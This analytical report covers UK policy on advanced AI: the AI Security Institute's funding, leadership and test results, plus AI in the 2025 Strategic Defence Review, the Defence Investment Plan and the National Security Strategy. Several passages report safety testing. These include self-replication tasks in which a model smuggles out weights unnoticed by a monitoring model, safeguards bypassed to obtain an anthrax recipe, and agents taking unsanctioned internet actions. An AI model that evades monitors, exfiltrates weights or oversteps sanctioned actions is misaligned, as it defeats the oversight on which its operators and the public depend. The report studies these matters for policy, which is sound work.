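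The £66 million is not by itself evidence that ministers increased the budget after the renaming, because Sunak's government had already conditionally promised steady funding to the end of the decade. The £120 million that The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported on the eve of the 2026 Budget equals nearly two years of the current budget, and would raise annual spending by about 60% if spread over three years.

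techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) places that sum within a package of more than £415 million for AI security. The package's largest item is £165 million for biosecurity, and the rest pays for work on cyber defence. More than two-thirds of the new security money therefore went to bodies and programmes other than the institute.

The institute also gives grants. In 2025 it offered £5 million through a Challenge Fund, with up to £200,000 for each project according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That would pay for at least 25 projects. A second programme, the Alignment Project, funds outside researchers. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced the programme's first 60 projects and total funding of £27 million, which would average £450,000 each if those projects received all of it. The £27 million includes contributions from partners,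 but it is more than three times the £8 million that ministers reported as the largest sum for the Sovereign AI Unit's first year.

The institute's leaders came to include people closer to the intelligence services and the prime minister. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. He wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that the institute's mission had "sharpened and accelerated" during the year. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2026 she became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

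By then, according to the Cabinet Office fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, Burnham's reorganisation of July 2026 had moved the institute from Kyle's old department to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government for the prime minister. Responsibility for AI strategy and for spreading AI in the public sector moved with it. The institute gained a shorter route to the prime minister, but it shares a department with the officials whose job is to promote the technology it tests.

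### The Frontier AI Trends Report

On 18 December 2025 the institute published its first public overview of its findings from two years of testing. Officials wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) that they wanted to counter hype and misinformation. According to the government's press notice, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the results came from controlled tests, not real-world use.

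The AI Security Institute plotted the best score any model had reached by each date. It reported that in cyber security, models in 2023 could manage apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. In 2025 models completed their first expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years. In software, models succeeded at hour-long tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

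The most discussed result concerned self-replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself to other computers without help. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The test suite, RepliBench, tests component abilities such as obtaining computing power. In one task, an AI system had to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing.

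A 60% success rate on such tasks does not mean a model has a 60% chance of replicating itself, because it would have to complete every stage in sequence. If there were five stages and a model had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). A real agent could raise that figure by retrying failed stages, while real companies' defences would lower it. The AI Security Institute cautioned that several of these abilities were improving only in controlled, simplified environments. It called loss of control hypothetical and uncertain, but "taken seriously by many experts", a less sceptical description than the government's in 2023.

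The results on safeguards were more mixed. For certain kinds of malicious request, testers needed 40 times more expert effort to get past the safeguards of one model than those of another released six months apart. They still found weaknesses in every system, so Kyle's finding of February 2025 stood, but attacking the best-protected models now took more skill or patience. The Indian Express reported that the institute's specialists got a recipe for anthrax from a chatbot by sending it thousands of automated prompts. They also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

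Leung told reporters that AI development "continues to be very, very fast", according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Her evidence included an estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had doubled every eight months, but this was out of date within weeks.

### The cyber evaluations of 2026

The institute tests cyber ability in two ways. Its narrow tasks each measure a particular skill at one of four difficulty levels. On its cyber ranges, which it described as simulated networks containing vulnerabilities, an agent must plan and carry out a whole attack.

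Researchers use the narrow tasks to estimate a time horizon, much as METR does for software, but according to CyberScoop they require a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. In November 2025 they estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months (about 2.8-fold growth a year), according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In February 2026 they revised the estimate to every 4.7 months since late 2024 (nearly 6-fold growth a year). Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. The researchers did not know whether this was the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

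The best-known cyber range is "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a seven-step industrial control system attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

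These counts are more impressive than they look because the chain is so long. If an agent had the same independent chance of success at each of the 32 steps and could not retry, it would need a success rate of about 98.4% per step to finish 6 runs in 10, and about 96.3% to finish 3 in 10. Agents can usually retry, so the true rate per step may be lower, but an agent that often got lost would rarely reach the end.

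Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 26% to 88% for 6 successes in 10, and about 7% to 65% for 3 in 10. The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty, since Mythos Preview did worse on the seven-step "Cooling Tower" than on the 32-step simulation. The institute acknowledged that its evidence does not show how models would perform against defended company systems. The simulated networks had weaknesses for the agents to find. However, a criminal needs to find only one badly defended network to attack.

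The institute also published results for models whose weights anyone can download. It tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found that open-weight models now lagged the frontier in cyber ability by less than the six to ten months it had measured for those released between January and September 2025. This matters for policy because a developer can restrict who uses Mythos Preview but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Publishing the results also showed that the institute was not keeping all its findings on foreign models secret, although Kyle's remarks in Munich had suggested it might. In August 2026 it emerged that agents under test had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

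This work requires access to the models. In April 2026 the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States that could test Mythos Preview, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Politico reported in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. The institute confirmed that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. Narayan said in October that ministers had been working with Washington and the developers to retain access, and that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

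### The letter to Burnham

In a letter dated 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) told the prime minister where it thought AI was going. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and the exchange appears in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It stressed its uncertainty, but thought that without a change of course AI's abilities might outpace people's capacity to supervise and restrain it.

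The institute also told Burnham that existing safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The alignment team had written nearly the same thing in May 2025. The claim about AI building AI was more significant, because officials had planned in 2023 to watch for this development and the institute was now reporting that it had begun.

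Burnham gave the institute more to do. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. He also asked the developers to be transparent and to work with the institute.

### The three readings against the record

The renaming could have meant that officials expected less of AI, that they expected more and saw it as a security matter, or that they were responding to politics in Washington and at home. The institute's record tells against the first of these and leaves the other two standing:

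| What happened | Lower expectations | More capable AI as a security matter | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute expanded work on control and alignment | Contradicts it | Fits | Not predicted |
| It continued work on cyber, chemical and biological misuse | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
| It set up a criminal misuse team | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| It dropped bias | Fits | Does not explain it | Fits best |
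| A former GCHQ official became director | Not predicted | Fits | Not predicted |
| The 2026 Budget added £120 million | Contradicts it | Fits | Not predicted |
| The institute received no regulatory powers | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |

The institute assigned three teams and a grant programme to loss of control, which was the strongest evidence against the reading that officials expected less of advanced AI. Its new work on crime, which seemed in February to support that reading, remained a small part of what it did.

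The evidence for the security reading is good, but some of it dates from long after the renaming. The October 2026 money came twenty months later, from a different prime minister and after a summer of incidents with AI agents. It shows what Burnham's government expected in 2026 but very little about what Kyle expected in February 2025. The May 2025 agenda is much closer to the renaming, and the work in it must have been under way before May.

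The agenda has a different weakness as evidence of ministers' views, because specialists wrote it. Many of them had come from AI companies and universities where people routinely discussed AGI, and ministers may simply have let them continue. In that case the research shows what the institute's staff expected, and ministers' silence on the subject in their own documents is better evidence of what ministers thought. The £240 million weakens this argument a little, because governments seldom spend that much on a body without some belief in its purpose. But the government could also have funded the institute for the international influence that Clifford described.

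Politics still best explains why the institute dropped bias from its work. The word "safety" also went out of favour elsewhere. The international network of such institutes now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after Britain and the United States pressed for a new name. Ministers may have hoped the institute's change would please Washington, but it did not protect the institute's access to American models in September 2026.

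The institute's lack of power to compel testing is the part of its record that fits the security reading least well. A government that expected models to become dangerous, and had tests showing that their safeguards could be broken, had a strong reason to make testing compulsory. Ministers gave the institute more money, a more senior place in government and a direct line to the prime minister, but companies remained free to refuse its requests. Transformer noted in 2026 that the institute lacked direct regulatory powers, although it appeared to have more influence across government than its American counterpart did in Washington.

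## AI in the Strategic Defence Review

The AI Security Institute studies AI mainly as a source of danger, whereas the Ministry of Defence (MOD) is interested in it because British forces may have to fight opponents who use it well. Outside reviewers whom Starmer appointed in July 2024 wrote *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (UK government, 2025), and ministers accepted all 62 of their recommendations. The reviewers finished the text between December 2024 and May 2025, and were still writing when Kyle warned in Munich about losing control of AGI. The review mentions AGI but not the loss of control.

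### Two mentions of AGI

The Strategic Defence Review first mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a box on technologies that are changing warfare. It describes forecasts of when AGI will occur as "uncertain but shortening, with profound implications for Defence". A footnote defines AGI as AI that matches or surpasses people's ability to understand, learn and apply knowledge "across a range of situations unaided". The review does not define AI itself or use the terms "frontier AI" or "transformative AI".

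This definition is looser than it first appears, because the Strategic Defence Review doesn't specify how wide the range of situations must be. A chatbot that can discuss both tax law and chemistry already covers quite a wide range. The word "unaided" is more demanding, since most AI agents still need people to set up their work and check it, but the Review doesn't include a test for it.

The Strategic Defence Review refers to "when" AGI will occur, which assumes that it will, although in 2023 some of the experts whom the government consulted thought it never would. The review is more cautious about timing, and gives no date and does not cite any of the forecasts. "Shortening" describes only the direction in which forecasts have moved. Someone who once expected AGI in 2070 and now expects it in 2050 has a shorter forecast, but could still believe that most of the equipment in the review will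 be obsolete before AGI arrives.

The second mention of AGI is in a passage about funding. The Strategic Defence Review argues that data and digital systems should not have to compete for money with missiles, ships and tanks, partly because these systems help in "preparing the ground" for AGI's potential impact. The review makes no other practical use of the idea. The passage is weak evidence that the reviewers expected AGI soon, because the armed forces would need the same networks and data for much simpler AI. None of the 62 recommendations mentions AGI or makes anyone responsible for watching for it.

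The ministry's definition of AI was older and much broader. Its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 defined AI as a family of general-purpose technologies that let machines do things that normally take human or biological intelligence, especially by learning from data. That definition covers both chatbots and software that picks out a submarine's sound from background noise. The 2022 strategy used "general-purpose" to mean that the technologies had many uses, while the 2025 footnote uses the idea of generality to describe a single system. The reviewers therefore added a category that the 2022 definition didn't separate out, but most of their proposals concern the older and narrower kind of AI.

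### What the forces would use AI for

The Strategic Defence Review draws many of its examples from Ukraine. John Healey, then defence secretary, wrote in his foreword that drones now kill more people there than traditional artillery does. Cheap drones can also destroy expensive equipment, or make an opponent use up missiles shooting them down, and the Review concludes that autonomy and AI will change "the economics of Defence". It also notes that new versions of military technology now often appear within days or weeks, while the MOD has taken an average of six and a half years to award a contract worth more than £20 million.

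Much of the AI in the review is decision support, meaning software that sorts information and suggests what to do. The army's Project ASGARD combines surveillance, data networks and AI with artillery, missiles and drones so that soldiers can find and hit targets at longer range. The air force has a similar project, NEXUS, for air defence. The navy plans to use AI to detect Russian submarines in acoustic data from the North Atlantic, under a scheme called Atlantic Bastion. The review also calls for AI to help intelligence staff with data that is growing too fast for people to read.

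The other main use is in uncrewed vehicles. The Strategic Defence Review says the army will probably need a "20-40-40" mix, with 20% of its capability in crewed platforms, such as tanks. These would control another 40% that are reusable, such as surveillance drones, and the last 40% would be shells, missiles and drones that attack once. Aircraft carriers would fly drones alongside crewed F-35 jets. The Review calls for uncrewed and autonomous systems in the force "in high numbers" within five years.

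An uncrewed drone may still have a pilot on the ground, whereas an autonomous drone chooses at least some of its own actions. The Strategic Defence Review usually puts the words "uncrewed" and "autonomous" side by side, so readers cannot tell how much independence the machines are meant to have.

The Strategic Defence Review also asks the MOD to automate at least 20% of its human resources, finance and commercial work by July 2028, partly so that some 5,000 military staff in such jobs can move to the front line. This is one of the review's more believable targets, because current language models are suited to much of the paperwork involved.

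None of these uses needs AI with general ability. A drone that recognises a tank, for example, has to do one job quickly, perhaps with its radio link jammed. In air combat, the hardest job it considered, the review expected a crewed aircraft to remain central until AI and autonomy reach "the necessary levels of capability and trust". This is the review's clearest conditional statement about AI's progress, but it did not estimate when AI would reach that level or explain how the air force would know.

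### The digital targeting web

The review's largest AI project is the "digital targeting web", a network that would connect every service's sensors to every service's weapons. The reviewers divide it into sensors, "deciders" and "effectors", their word for anything that can destroy or disable a target. An attack might go as follows:

1. A sensor, such as a ship's radar or a satellite, detects a possible target.
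2. The sensor's data goes into a shared "data fabric", which combines information that different units hold in different formats.
3. AI software compares the new data with what the forces already know, and helps to identify the target and the ways of attacking it.
4. A decider chooses whether to attack, and with what.
5. The chosen effector attacks. It could be an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation.

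Any sensor could in principle guide any weapon, which would give commanders more choice. Linking each of 20 sensors separately to each of 30 weapons would take 600 links (20 × 30), but connecting them all to one network would take only 50 (20 + 30). This is why the Strategic Defence Review emphasises common data standards and the sockets on drones. According to the Review, the army, navy and air force had developed separately and joined up only on the battlefield.

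The same design could let an opponent who breaks into the shared network disrupt many weapons at once. The Review called the MOD's existing cyber risk "intolerable" and called for old computer systems to be retired to reduce it. The web also depends on a secure cloud for information classified as Secret, which the MOD still had to complete. Earlier efforts to modernise the MOD's computing had suffered from the loss of central funding, patchy standards and a shortage of skilled staff.

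The Strategic Defence Review sets a single shared goal with a deadline. It calls for a basic working version of the digital targeting web in 2026 and delivery in 2027, with quarterly progress reports to the defence secretary. A concrete project may well force the services to agree on standards that they would otherwise discuss for years. But two years is very short for an organisation that had been taking more than six to sign a large contract. The Review also does not specify how many sensors and weapons the web must connect by 2027, so a small network linking a few units could count as delivery.

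The Strategic Defence Review also leaves it unclear whether a person or a machine makes the decisions. Its introduction describes military systems "making decisions at machine-speed", but its passage on ASGARD refers to "machine-speed decision support", which leaves the decision with a person. The MOD's policy on responsible AI, which accompanied its 2022 strategy, requires human involvement in weapons that select and attack targets, to a degree that depends on the context. The targeting web is meant to be fast, which puts that policy under pressure. If software proposes a target within seconds and the enemy may move within a minute, an officer can approve the attack without time to check the proposal.

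The stated cost of the targeting web also varied between documents. In his foreword, Healey promised "more than £1bn" for it, while a summary, *The Strategic Defence Review 2025 two pager* (2025), has "up to £1bn". *UK commits over £1bn to cyber and digital defence*, on the technology news site Computing, reports more than £1 billion for cyber and digital capabilities overall, with the targeting web at the centre. The project's cost was probably still a rough estimate in June 2025.

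### Sums and deadlines

The reviewers called a shift towards autonomy and AI "an immediate priority" for the conventional forces. Their commitments and those in Healey's foreword are easier to compare side by side:

| Commitment | Sum | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Digital targeting web | More than £1 billion | Basic version in 2026, delivery in 2027 |
| UK Defence Innovation, to buy and adapt commercial technology | At least £400 million a year | New system for science and innovation by December 2025 |
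| Novel technologies | At least 10% of the equipment procurement budget each year | New approach to procurement by March 2026 |
| Next-generation digital platforms | At least 10% of digital platform spending to move to them each year | Every year |
| Defence AI Investment Fund | No figure | No date |
| Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre | No figure | First working version by February 2026 |
| Digital Warfighter group, specialists who deploy beside front-line troops | No figure | July 2026 |

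The AI fund is the only item on this list with neither a sum nor a date. The Strategic Defence Review recommends that it be "protected", meaning that the ministry could not spend it on other things, but that protection has little value until the fund's size is decided. The Review also recommends that the fund support the most promising uses first.

The 10% rule for novel technologies could be much bigger. Healey's foreword mentions a new annual budget of £11 billion for equipment. If the rule applies to all of that, it would direct about £1.1 billion a year to new technology. The money does not have to go on AI, however, since laser weapons and quantum sensors would presumably also qualify, and the ministry will decide what counts as novel.

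Spending on autonomous systems is less clear. *The Strategic Defence Review 2025 two pager* promises to double investment in them during this Parliament, but the review's foreword, as updated in July 2025, promises only to invest in innovation in them. The review does not include the £4 billion that ministers cited for autonomy at the launch. The promise to double investment is difficult to check without a starting figure and a definition of an autonomous system.

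The Strategic Defence Review also suggested how the armed forces could benefit from the Action Plan. Companies could build AI data centres on MOD sites, and the ministry would receive income and a claim on some of the capacity in a crisis. The MOD owns about 1% of Britain's land, and its sites already have guards and fences.

### Planning to 2035

The Strategic Defence Review looks at the world up to 2040 and sets out a vision for the armed forces by 2035, because the ministry plans in ten-year cycles. Ten years is a long time in AI development. The review says that technology is developing faster than ever in human history, but it does not estimate how fast AI is improving.

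A year later, Healey and four of the ministry's other senior leaders did give a figure for the pace of AI progress. *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (UK government, 2026), their letter of 10 June to everyone who works in defence, states that AI models' capabilities are "now doubling every four months". They cited no source and did not explain what was doubling. They probably meant the length of task that an AI system can complete, which METR and the AI Security Institute had both found to be rising at around that rate.

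The reviewers had set targets for how quickly the ministry should sign contracts. At Healey's rate, AI would change a great deal even within those targets:

| Kind of purchase | Time to contract | AI improvement in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial technology | 3 months (target) | 1.7 times |
| Upgrades to existing equipment | 1 year (target) | 8 times |
| Major platforms, such as ships | 2 years (target) | 64 times |
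| Average contract above £20 million before the review | 6.5 years | About 740,000 times |

The last figure is too absurd to plan on, since it would take an AI system from one-hour tasks to tasks that need about 85 years of continuous work. The trend will presumably slow or stop being meaningful before then. Even so, an official who writes a detailed specification for AI software and waits two years for the contract will probably buy something out of date. The Review's three-month target for commercial technology is a sensible response, and would be even if AI progressed at half the rate.

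Much of the review concerns equipment that will be in use long after the period covered by any AI forecast. The first of the new Dreadnought submarines, which will carry Britain's nuclear weapons, should begin patrols in the early 2030s, and the class should start retiring in the mid-2050s. The submarines are useful only if nobody can find them. The review recommends that the navy use AI to find Russian submarines, but its nuclear chapter does not consider whether Russia might one day use AI to find British ones. Officials may have studied this in secret, and a government would be unlikely to publish doubts about its own deterrent. Still, the published plan assumes that these submarines will stay hidden for another thirty years while AI improves at an unprecedented speed.

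The Strategic Defence Review deals with uncertainty mainly by not setting a fixed design for the armed forces. Earlier reviews set a size and shape for the forces and a date for reaching it. Under this one, the forces are supposed to keep changing as threats and technology do, and the defence secretary would receive an annual statement on what had changed. This approach suits software and drones but does not help much with submarines, which the ministry has to choose decades ahead.

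### Objections from two sides

The review may expect too much of AI. It found that the MOD has poor data, old computers and too few people with digital skills, and AI tools that depend on good data will not work well until the MOD fixes these problems. Ukraine may also be a misleading model, because its forces have fought without control of the air, while Britain expects to fight a major opponent only alongside NATO allies with much larger air forces. An enemy will also adapt to AI, for example by jamming drones' radio links or building decoys that fool image recognition.

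The review's most ambitious numerical target was to make the army ten times more lethal than it would be with a conventional armoured brigade. The review also recommended that the MOD "establish and track" a measure of lethality, so the target was set before the ministry had an agreed way of measuring it. Healey turned this aim into a promise to create an army that is ten times more lethal. He also claimed that whoever gets new technology to its forces quickest will win, which leaves out numbers, training and ammunition.

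The Strategic Defence Review was more careful than Healey. It said that advantage would come from combining new technologies with existing ones, not from any single advance. It kept tanks and attack helicopters, called for more ammunition and opposed any cut in the number of full-time troops, even as the forces come to rely more on autonomous machines. The army's 20-40-40 mix also includes plenty of ordinary shells. If AI disappointed, Britain would still have armed forces that could fight, though it would have wasted some money. The Review treated changing too slowly as the worse mistake, because forces that do not keep pace with technology "quickly risk becoming obsolete". Clifford had made a similar argument about the economy, but it has more support in defence because drones were already killing large numbers of soldiers.

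The other objection is that the Strategic Defence Review pays too little attention to more general AI. It names and defines AGI and calls its implications profound, but does not describe any of them. A general system could plan campaigns, design weapons or find flaws in software faster than any staff of experts, and an opponent might have one first. Several thousand drones would not be much help if that opponent had already disabled the network that controls them.

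*The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, found a comparable gap in the review's treatment of cyber power. It describes a "conceptual black hole" in strategy but presents the targeting web as a positive way forward for operations. The same could be said of AI. The reviewers had a good idea of how a brigade should use it next year, but almost no idea of how it might affect the balance of power between states.

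The reviewers could answer that nobody knows what AGI will look like, so any specific plan for it would be a guess. They recommended good data, secure networks, skilled staff and quick procurement, all of which would be useful whatever form AGI took. This is a strong argument about preparing British forces to use advanced AI, but a weaker one about preparing them to face someone else's, because forces must first notice that they need to adapt, and the reviewers created no duty to look for signs that AGI was close.

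The Strategic Defence Review discusses only those dangers of AI that come from opponents. It predicts that AI will make cyber threats harder to deal with and that Britain's competitors are unlikely to observe common ethical standards. It does not discuss whether British systems might act against their operators' intentions, although it calls for the force to become "dominated by AI, uncrewed, and autonomous systems". Commanders need weapons that obey them, so the subject belongs in a defence review even if one finds warnings about AGI far-fetched.

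The Strategic Defence Review comes closest to setting a trigger for action in its section on nuclear weapons. Britain promises not to use them against non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but reserves the right to review this promise if weapons of mass destruction, or "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact", make it necessary. The passage does not name AI, and the Review describes the policy as unchanged. A sufficiently destructive use of AI would seem to fit the wording, but a right to review the promise does not oblige ministers to act.

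### The taskforce of June 2026

The letter of 10 June 2026 announced the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (Taskforce RAID), to get AI to the front line faster. Its four areas of work are software that combines intelligence from many sources, a live picture of radio and radar signals in places where an enemy is jamming them, automated help with military planning, and swarms of AI-enabled drones.

These are close to the uses in the review, but the reviewers had written about AI mostly as a component of weapons and networks. In their letter, Healey and his colleagues described general-purpose models that nearly everyone in the ministry would use. They wrote that models had gone from completing basic tasks to "surpassing PhD-level intelligence" in a few years, and repeated a prediction that by the end of 2027 AI will complete in hours tasks that now take software engineers weeks. They wanted staff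 to "move away from scepticism" and make AI part of their daily work.

The claim about PhD-level intelligence goes beyond the evidence. Kyle had claimed in Munich only that models matched people with PhDs on particular sets of questions, and a model that does so may still misjudge whether a bridge will hold a tank. The exaggeration is understandable in a letter meant to change habits, but staff who believe it might check AI's work too carelessly.

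The UK government's letter also makes several commitments that are not in the Strategic Defence Review. The MOD will produce a regular briefing on what frontier AI can do and what opponents can do with it, and an assessment of how AI changes deterrence. It will also work with the AI Security Institute on ways to quickly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". These commitments partly address the objection about general AI, because somebody in the MOD now has to follow its progress.

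In the letter, the ministry also openly acknowledged its dependence on the United States. It wanted frontier models available at every level of secrecy as soon as possible, and planned to work with the American government to get them. Three months later the White House reportedly tried to delay the institute's access to new American models. If the White House can interrupt the access Britain uses for safety testing, it can probably interrupt access for military use too. Healey and his colleagues hoped to reduce the risk by buying from several suppliers, but that doesn't help much if the best suppliers are all subject to the American government.

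The Strategic Defence Review promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI", with detailed plans from each part of the ministry. The new approach would presumably replace much of the 2022 strategy.

### The Defence Investment Plan

The reviewers left most of the spending decisions to a Defence Investment Plan, which Healey had promised to complete in autumn 2025. The UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) appeared in the middle of the following year, after Dan Jarvis had replaced him. Jarvis allocated £298 billion to defence over four years, including more for the main AI projects than ministers had announced in 2025:

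| | Strategic Defence Review, 2025 | Defence Investment Plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital targeting web | More than £1 billion | £1.8 billion |
| Autonomous systems | Investment to double during this Parliament, according to the summary | Over £5 billion over four years |
| UK Defence Innovation | At least £400 million a year | £1.6 billion over four years |
| AI fund | No figure | £200 million, shared by Taskforce RAID and Project FRONTIER |
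| Period covered | Ten years | Four years, with spending from 2030 to 2035 left unallocated |

Some of these increases are smaller than they look. The £1.6 billion for UK Defence Innovation is £400 million a year for four years, the minimum in the review. The targeting web's budget has risen by up to 80%, but the £1.8 billion may include the cost of running and extending the web after 2027. Jarvis described the £5 billion in his foreword as funding for "advanced uncrewed systems" over the rest of this Parliament, which must end in 2029, but in the summary that follows as funding for "autonomous systems" over four years. Remotely piloted drones would count under the first description but not necessarily the second.

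The plan calls Taskforce RAID an "AI investment fund", so it seems to have become the protected fund that the reviewers wanted. If its £200 million, which it shares with another project, covers four years, that is £50 million a year. Britain would then be spending less on this fund for adopting military AI than on the AI Security Institute, which tests AI for danger and has a budget of £66 million a year. This comparison leaves out the AI in the targeting web, ASGARD and the drones.

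The whole £5 billion for autonomy is about 1.7% of the four-year total. Spending on the nuclear programme will rise by more than £20 billion compared with the previous four years, an increase more than four times the size of the autonomy budget. Jarvis allocated £300 million to autonomous jets that will fly beside crewed ones, and over £1.1 billion to keeping the crewed Typhoon fighter in service into the 2040s. The ministry evidently does not expect AI to replace fighter pilots soon. Equipment for AI is cheaper than submarines, so a small share of the budget could still buy a lot of it, but judging by these budgets, the government does not expect machines to take over most military work within a decade.

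Jarvis described AI, autonomy and uncrewed systems as "no longer capabilities of the future" and wrote that the new money reflected their growing maturity. His emphasis differs from that of the June letter, which justified urgency by how fast AI would improve. Starmer had taken the same approach as Jarvis in January 2025, when he answered Clifford's forecasts by writing that AI was already here. Ministers who justify spending by what AI can do today don't have to rely on forecasts that may prove wrong.

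The decision to leave money from 2030 to 2035 unallocated reveals more about expectations. The UK government's plan explains it by the need to respond to changing threats and to "seize new opportunities as technology advances". A ministry unsure what AI will be able to do in 2032 would be wise to keep some money back. Another explanation is that the government had little to allocate, because it has not yet shown how it will pay for its promise to raise defence spending to 3% of GDP in the next Parliament. The flexibility will also be limited, because the submarines, warheads and fighters that the ministry is ordering now will need large sums in the 2030s however AI develops.

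Jarvis reported that there is now a Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon and an Uncrewed Systems Taskforce. The MOD must report to Parliament each year on progress against the plan. The first report is due by July 2027, the year in which the reviewers wanted the targeting web delivered.

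## AI in the National Security Strategy

The UK government published the National Security Strategy on 24 June 2025, three weeks after the Strategic Defence Review. The Strategy uses the term "transformative AI" once, in the eighth paragraph of an opening chapter on the state of the world. It says that countries are competing in science and technology, particularly quantum computing, engineering biology and AI, and that the frontrunners "could achieve technological predominance". It considers this especially likely for a country with "a first-adopter advantage in the most promising fields (such as transformative AI)".

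The National Security Strategy does not define transformative AI or suggest when it might arrive. The terms "AGI", "superintelligence", "frontier AI" and "loss of control" do not appear in it. The Strategic Defence Review had just defined AGI in a footnote, so officials had a definition available. "Transformative AI" may have suited them better because it describes effects, and security officials care more about how a rival's AI changes the balance of power than about how closely it resembles a person. But a term based on effects needs some account of which effects it covers, and the strategy gives none.

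### First-adopter advantage

A first adopter is the first to use a technology widely, even if others invented it. The idea is attractive for Britain, which has no leading AI developer of its own but could still be the first to use AI bought from America in its army, intelligence agencies and factories.

Being first leads to predominance only if the lead lasts. Suppose two countries' AI doubles in capability every four months and one country is six months ahead. Its AI is then 2.8 times as capable as its rival's (2 to the power of 1.5), and that ratio stays constant. The ratio grows only if being ahead also makes a country's progress faster. If the leader's AI doubled every three months and the follower's still took four, the ratio would double each year, from 2.8 to about 23 after three years.

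The best argument for a widening gap is that AI can help to build better AI. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave as technology secretary, Kendall (2026) argued more generally that technology compounds, so a lead in one development can bring a lead in the next.

This argument works better for developers than for adopters. An American company can use its own models to improve them faster, but a British ministry that buys those models does not get this advantage. An early adopter mostly gains trained staff, reorganised offices and usable data. Rivals need time to copy these, but they can also learn from the first adopter's mistakes. For example, the British army was the first to use tanks, in 1916, but the German army used them far better in 1940.

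Elsewhere, the National Security Strategy was more sceptical about technological leads. It concluded from the use of commercial drones, jamming and AI in Ukraine that "we cannot assume that any technological edge will last without constant innovation". Both claims could be right if transformative AI were fundamentally different from drones, but the strategy did not argue that it would be.

Early adoption also depends on supply. The government expected the most successful technology companies to gain economic and political influence, and noted that democracies have less control than authoritarian states over private investment in them. A democratic government can therefore be a first adopter of a technology only if a company agrees to sell it and the company's own government does not object.

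### Forecasts, risks and duties

The strategy's most confident forecast bearing on AI is that innovation is so fast that international regulations, safety standards and law enforcement "will struggle to keep pace". It attaches no date or condition to this forecast. If ministers believed it, they had a reason to write rules sooner or to look for controls that would work without them. In January they had promised to consult on legislation for the most powerful models, but the strategy does not mention this. It lists regulation among the national capacities that Britain should build, along with data, research, investment and talent.

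Ministers were willing to set a date for preparing for another uncertain technology, quantum computing. Under the strategy, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, was to help organisations move by 2035 to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. When ministers wrote the strategy, nobody had publicly shown a quantum computer that could break ordinary encryption. The quantum threat is easier to plan for because cryptographers already have replacement encryption to install, whereas nobody has an equivalent for transformative AI.

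The claim about predominance is conditional on some country adopting the technology first. Unlike their predecessors in 2023, officials did not discuss whether developers would manage to build transformative AI or what might stop them.

The National Security Strategy called for new measures to "anticipate and prepare for risks" from science and technology, "such as in the fields of AI or biology", and added that these risks might interact with other threats. That wording could cover both misuse and loss of control. Other passages lean towards misuse, such as the predictions that new technologies would make organised crime easier to enter and that some new weapons would reach a wider range of hostile groups. Four months earlier Kyle, a member of the same cabinet, had told the Munich conference that losing control of AGI would be catastrophic, but the strategy does not mention his warning.

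The National Security Strategy mentions AI and biology in the same sentence, but the government announced more than £1 billion for a network of National Biosecurity Centres and gave no figure for work on the risks of AI. The AI Security Institute, which works on those risks, did have funding from elsewhere. Apart from £4 billion for autonomous military systems, the only sum in the strategy specifically for AI is £25 million for fellowships to bring overseas researchers to Britain.

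The government organised its plans into a "national security agenda for AI" with three pillars:

| Pillar | Main measures | Date or sum in the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Build national capability | AI Growth Zones and sovereign compute | Compute to grow at least 20-fold by 2030 |
| Accelerate adoption | An AI Adoption Fund for high-growth sectors, and support for companies that check AI systems | None |
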